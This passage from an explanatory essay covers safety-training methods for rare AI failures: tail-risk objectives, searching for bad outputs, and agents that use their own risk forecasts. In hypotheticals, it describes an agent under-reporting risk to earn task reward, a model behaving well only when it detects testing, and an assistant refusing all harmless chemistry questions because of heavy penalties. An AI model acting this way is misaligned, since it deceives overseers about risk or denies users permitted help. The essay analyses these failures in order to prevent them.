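*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the extrapolation usually overestimates the risk of failure, but can underestimate it when the test set misses a rare type of failure. In one experiment, a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and about 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were unusually dangerous. Test sets contained an average of 0.15 such layouts, so about 86% would have none, while a deployment contained about three.

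Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the extrapolated risk and the actual risk on a larger set of cases. Used alone, this loss often made models more predictable by making them more dangerous, so their method also blocks the parts of each update that would raise the risk on a task.

They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to keep a password secret from users. The squared forecast error, measured on the log probability of revealing the password, fell about 60-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks reduced that error less than 20-fold. It prevented leaks about equally well, but changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times as much. Both experiments used artificial mixtures of easy and dangerous cases, so it isn't clear how well the method would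 handle failures that arise naturally.

### Average costs and worst cases

Safety training often uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe the standard objective as maximising the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d. Their own version uses a fixed penalty:

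$$\max_\theta\; E[r]-\lambda\max\bigl(E[c]-d,\,0\bigr).$$

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the best model exceeds the limit only slightly. If rewards range from 0 to 10, λ must be about 100,000 to keep the excess below 0.0001. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value. They enforce the limit only on average because enforcing it for every response would make training brittle.

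An average cost can hide rare disasters, especially if the cost scale has a maximum. The cost model from Pandit and colleagues gives scores between 0 and 1, so a response that causes thousands of deaths can't count for much more than one that causes a single injury. If the limit on average cost is 0.01, a model could give the worst possible response once in every 100 attempts and still comply.

Some researchers therefore focus on the worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. This average is called the conditional value at risk:

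$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=E\bigl[Z\mid Z\le \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\bigr].$$

Z is the reward, and VaR is the level that a fraction α of rewards fall below. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 has a reward of −1,000 and the rest have a reward of zero. The overall average is −0.1, but the average of the worst 1% is −10. The objective in effect multiplies the weight of the worst 1% by 100 and gives the rest no weight.

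Stochastic dominance is a broader approach. One model's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if, at every cost level, it is no more likely to exceed that level. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the cost distribution of the model in training with that of a reference model, and require

$$\int_0^1\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\theta(u)\bigr)_+\,du\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

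Q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of responses don't exceed, κ is the required improvement, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Developers can also give more weight to the highest costs. Chittepu and colleagues report fewer harmful responses than with a limit on average cost, including on a test unlike the training data, with similar helpfulness.

However, the formula counts only improvements, so a model can satisfy it while its worst responses get worse. Suppose 99% of responses have a cost of 1 and the other 1% have a cost of 10. If training lowers the cost of the common responses to 0 and raises the cost of the rare ones to 50, the integral is 0.99, which counts as a large improvement, and the average cost falls from 1.09 to 0.50. Putting extra weight on the highest costs would make the common improvements count for less, but the formula still wouldn't penalise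 the increase from 10 to 50.

### Searching for bad outputs during training

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces one. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer and provide fewer corrections. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model to find them. Its target distribution is

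$$\sigma(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)},$$

where p(y) is the probability that the main model produces response y, r(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. With β = 10, a response whose reward is 1 lower than that of the others becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to them. If it had a chance of 1 in a million, it would now turn up about 2% of the time. The main model then continues ordinary reinforcement learning, with an extra term that lowers the probability of whatever the search finds.

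In a small test, DistilGPT2, an early language model, continued the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. Most of the bad outputs were swear words. The outputs were so short that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of the bad ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then only slightly. With the search, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward stayed about the same. Every method used the same number of samples, so the search model didn't benefit from extra ones.

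The method changes the weights as well as the sampling. The extra term pushes down the probability of bad responses with a fixed strength, however rare they have become. A developer who only wanted a less noisy estimate of the average cost would instead adjust each response's contribution for how much more often the search produced it, as Angell and colleagues do.

### Agents that consult their own forecasts

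Suppose an AI agent manages the warehouse and decides when to order an inspection. If its developer trained its forecasts with the earlier weight of 49,999 on fires and the agent then applies the threshold of 1 in 50,000, the agent counts the cost of a fire twice. It will order an inspection whenever the true chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 2.5 billion.

The developer could undo the weight before applying the threshold, but it is simpler not to distort the forecast. The agent may also use the same forecast to choose an insurance policy and to decide where to store chemicals and whether to call a fire engineer. Mistakes have different consequences in each of these decisions, but all of them can start from the same undistorted probability.

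If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and reporting a high risk stops the task, the agent can get more reward by reporting a lower risk than it estimates. A developer can counter this by grading the forecasts separately with a proper scoring rule and keeping that score independent of whether the task went ahead.

Those forecasts are harder to check because the agent's decisions affect which outcomes anyone observes. If the agent overestimates the danger of an action and always avoids it, nobody will see an outcome that reveals the mistake. An underestimate may come to light through a disaster. Developers would need simulations or records of similar actions taken by others.

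An agent with accurate forecasts could still act badly. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model looks for signs of being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation in deployment at least some small probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. This tests what the agent does, so the accuracy of its forecasts doesn't affect the result.

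### Arguments for and against weights

An average can take full account of disasters, although people who favour tail objectives argue that it neglects them. Chittepu and colleagues make this argument for fields such as medicine, where a hospital might want almost no harmful outputs even if that made the model less helpful. In an average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 counts for as much as a certain loss of 0.1, so disasters get their full weight if their severity is scored realistically and training includes enough cases. Using a scale without a low maximum helps meet the first condition, and searching for failures helps meet the second.

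Some developers will want to avoid a disaster even when the expected loss alone wouldn't justify the precautions. Wu and Hilton mention behaviour so catastrophic that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. An accurate average can't reflect that preference, so these developers need a tail objective or a strict limit on the chance of disaster.

A stronger argument for cost weights is that no later step applies a decision threshold to an assistant's output, so training has to account for how harmful each error is. Putting the weights in a reward doesn't distort a forecast, because the probability that an assistant writes arson instructions isn't an estimate of anything, and the training is meant to lower it.

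The penalty for harmful responses may not need to be very large, however. Even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.1, as before), a harmful response whose reward is 1 lower than the others' should in theory fall from a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22 million. If its reward is 2 lower, the chance should fall to about 1 in 500 billion. In practice, training may never reach such low rates, because the model stops producing the harmful responses that training needs to penalise.

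Heavy weights can also cause needless refusals. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for a helpful answer, a penalty of 999 for an answer that an automated judge labels harmful, and 0 for refusing. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers about chemistry, answering has an expected reward of −9, so the assistant maximizes its reward by refusing every such question. With a penalty of 9, the expected reward would be 0.90, and answering would be better than refusing.

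Pandit and colleagues give an example of such a false alarm. A novelist asked how a character might realistically pick a lock, and the response said that this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. An existing cost model gave the response a harm score of 0.80, while Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained on labels of harmful and harmless responses, gave it 0.05. Improving the cost model matters more as the penalty for harm grows, because a larger penalty also magnifies the model's mistakes.

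Another objection is that weights make training noisy, because they make rare corrections larger but no more frequent. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, reports that estimates of the worst-case average become unstable when the tolerated chance of exceeding a limit is small. Zhao and colleagues say that penalising bad outputs more heavily usually lowers average performance.

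Resampling can remove much of this noise. If a harmful response has a chance of 1 in a million, an estimate from 1,000 ordinary samples has a standard error about 32 times as large as that chance. Suppose a search model produces harmful responses 10% of the time, with the same relative frequencies among them as in the original model. After correcting for the higher rate of harmful responses, the standard error from 1,000 samples is only about a tenth of the chance. A real search will be less efficient and may miss some kinds of failure, but it can add information that a larger penalty can't.

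The objection about distorted beliefs applies most clearly to detectors and to the forecasts that agents use. It applies less clearly to an assistant that also gives forecasts, because the same network does both jobs. Training the assistant to avoid harmful responses could change its risk forecasts, even if developers put no cost weights on those forecasts. The experiments on post-training give some reason for concern, so developers should test the forecasts again after safety training.

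The most defensible approach is therefore to train forecasts with a proper score, account for the costs of errors in the threshold or the reward, and look for more of the rare cases. Developers can search for an assistant's harmful responses because they can run it as often as they like, but they can't generate more examples of warehouse fires that way. Better forecasts of rare events in the world still depend on records, experiments and knowledge of what causes them.
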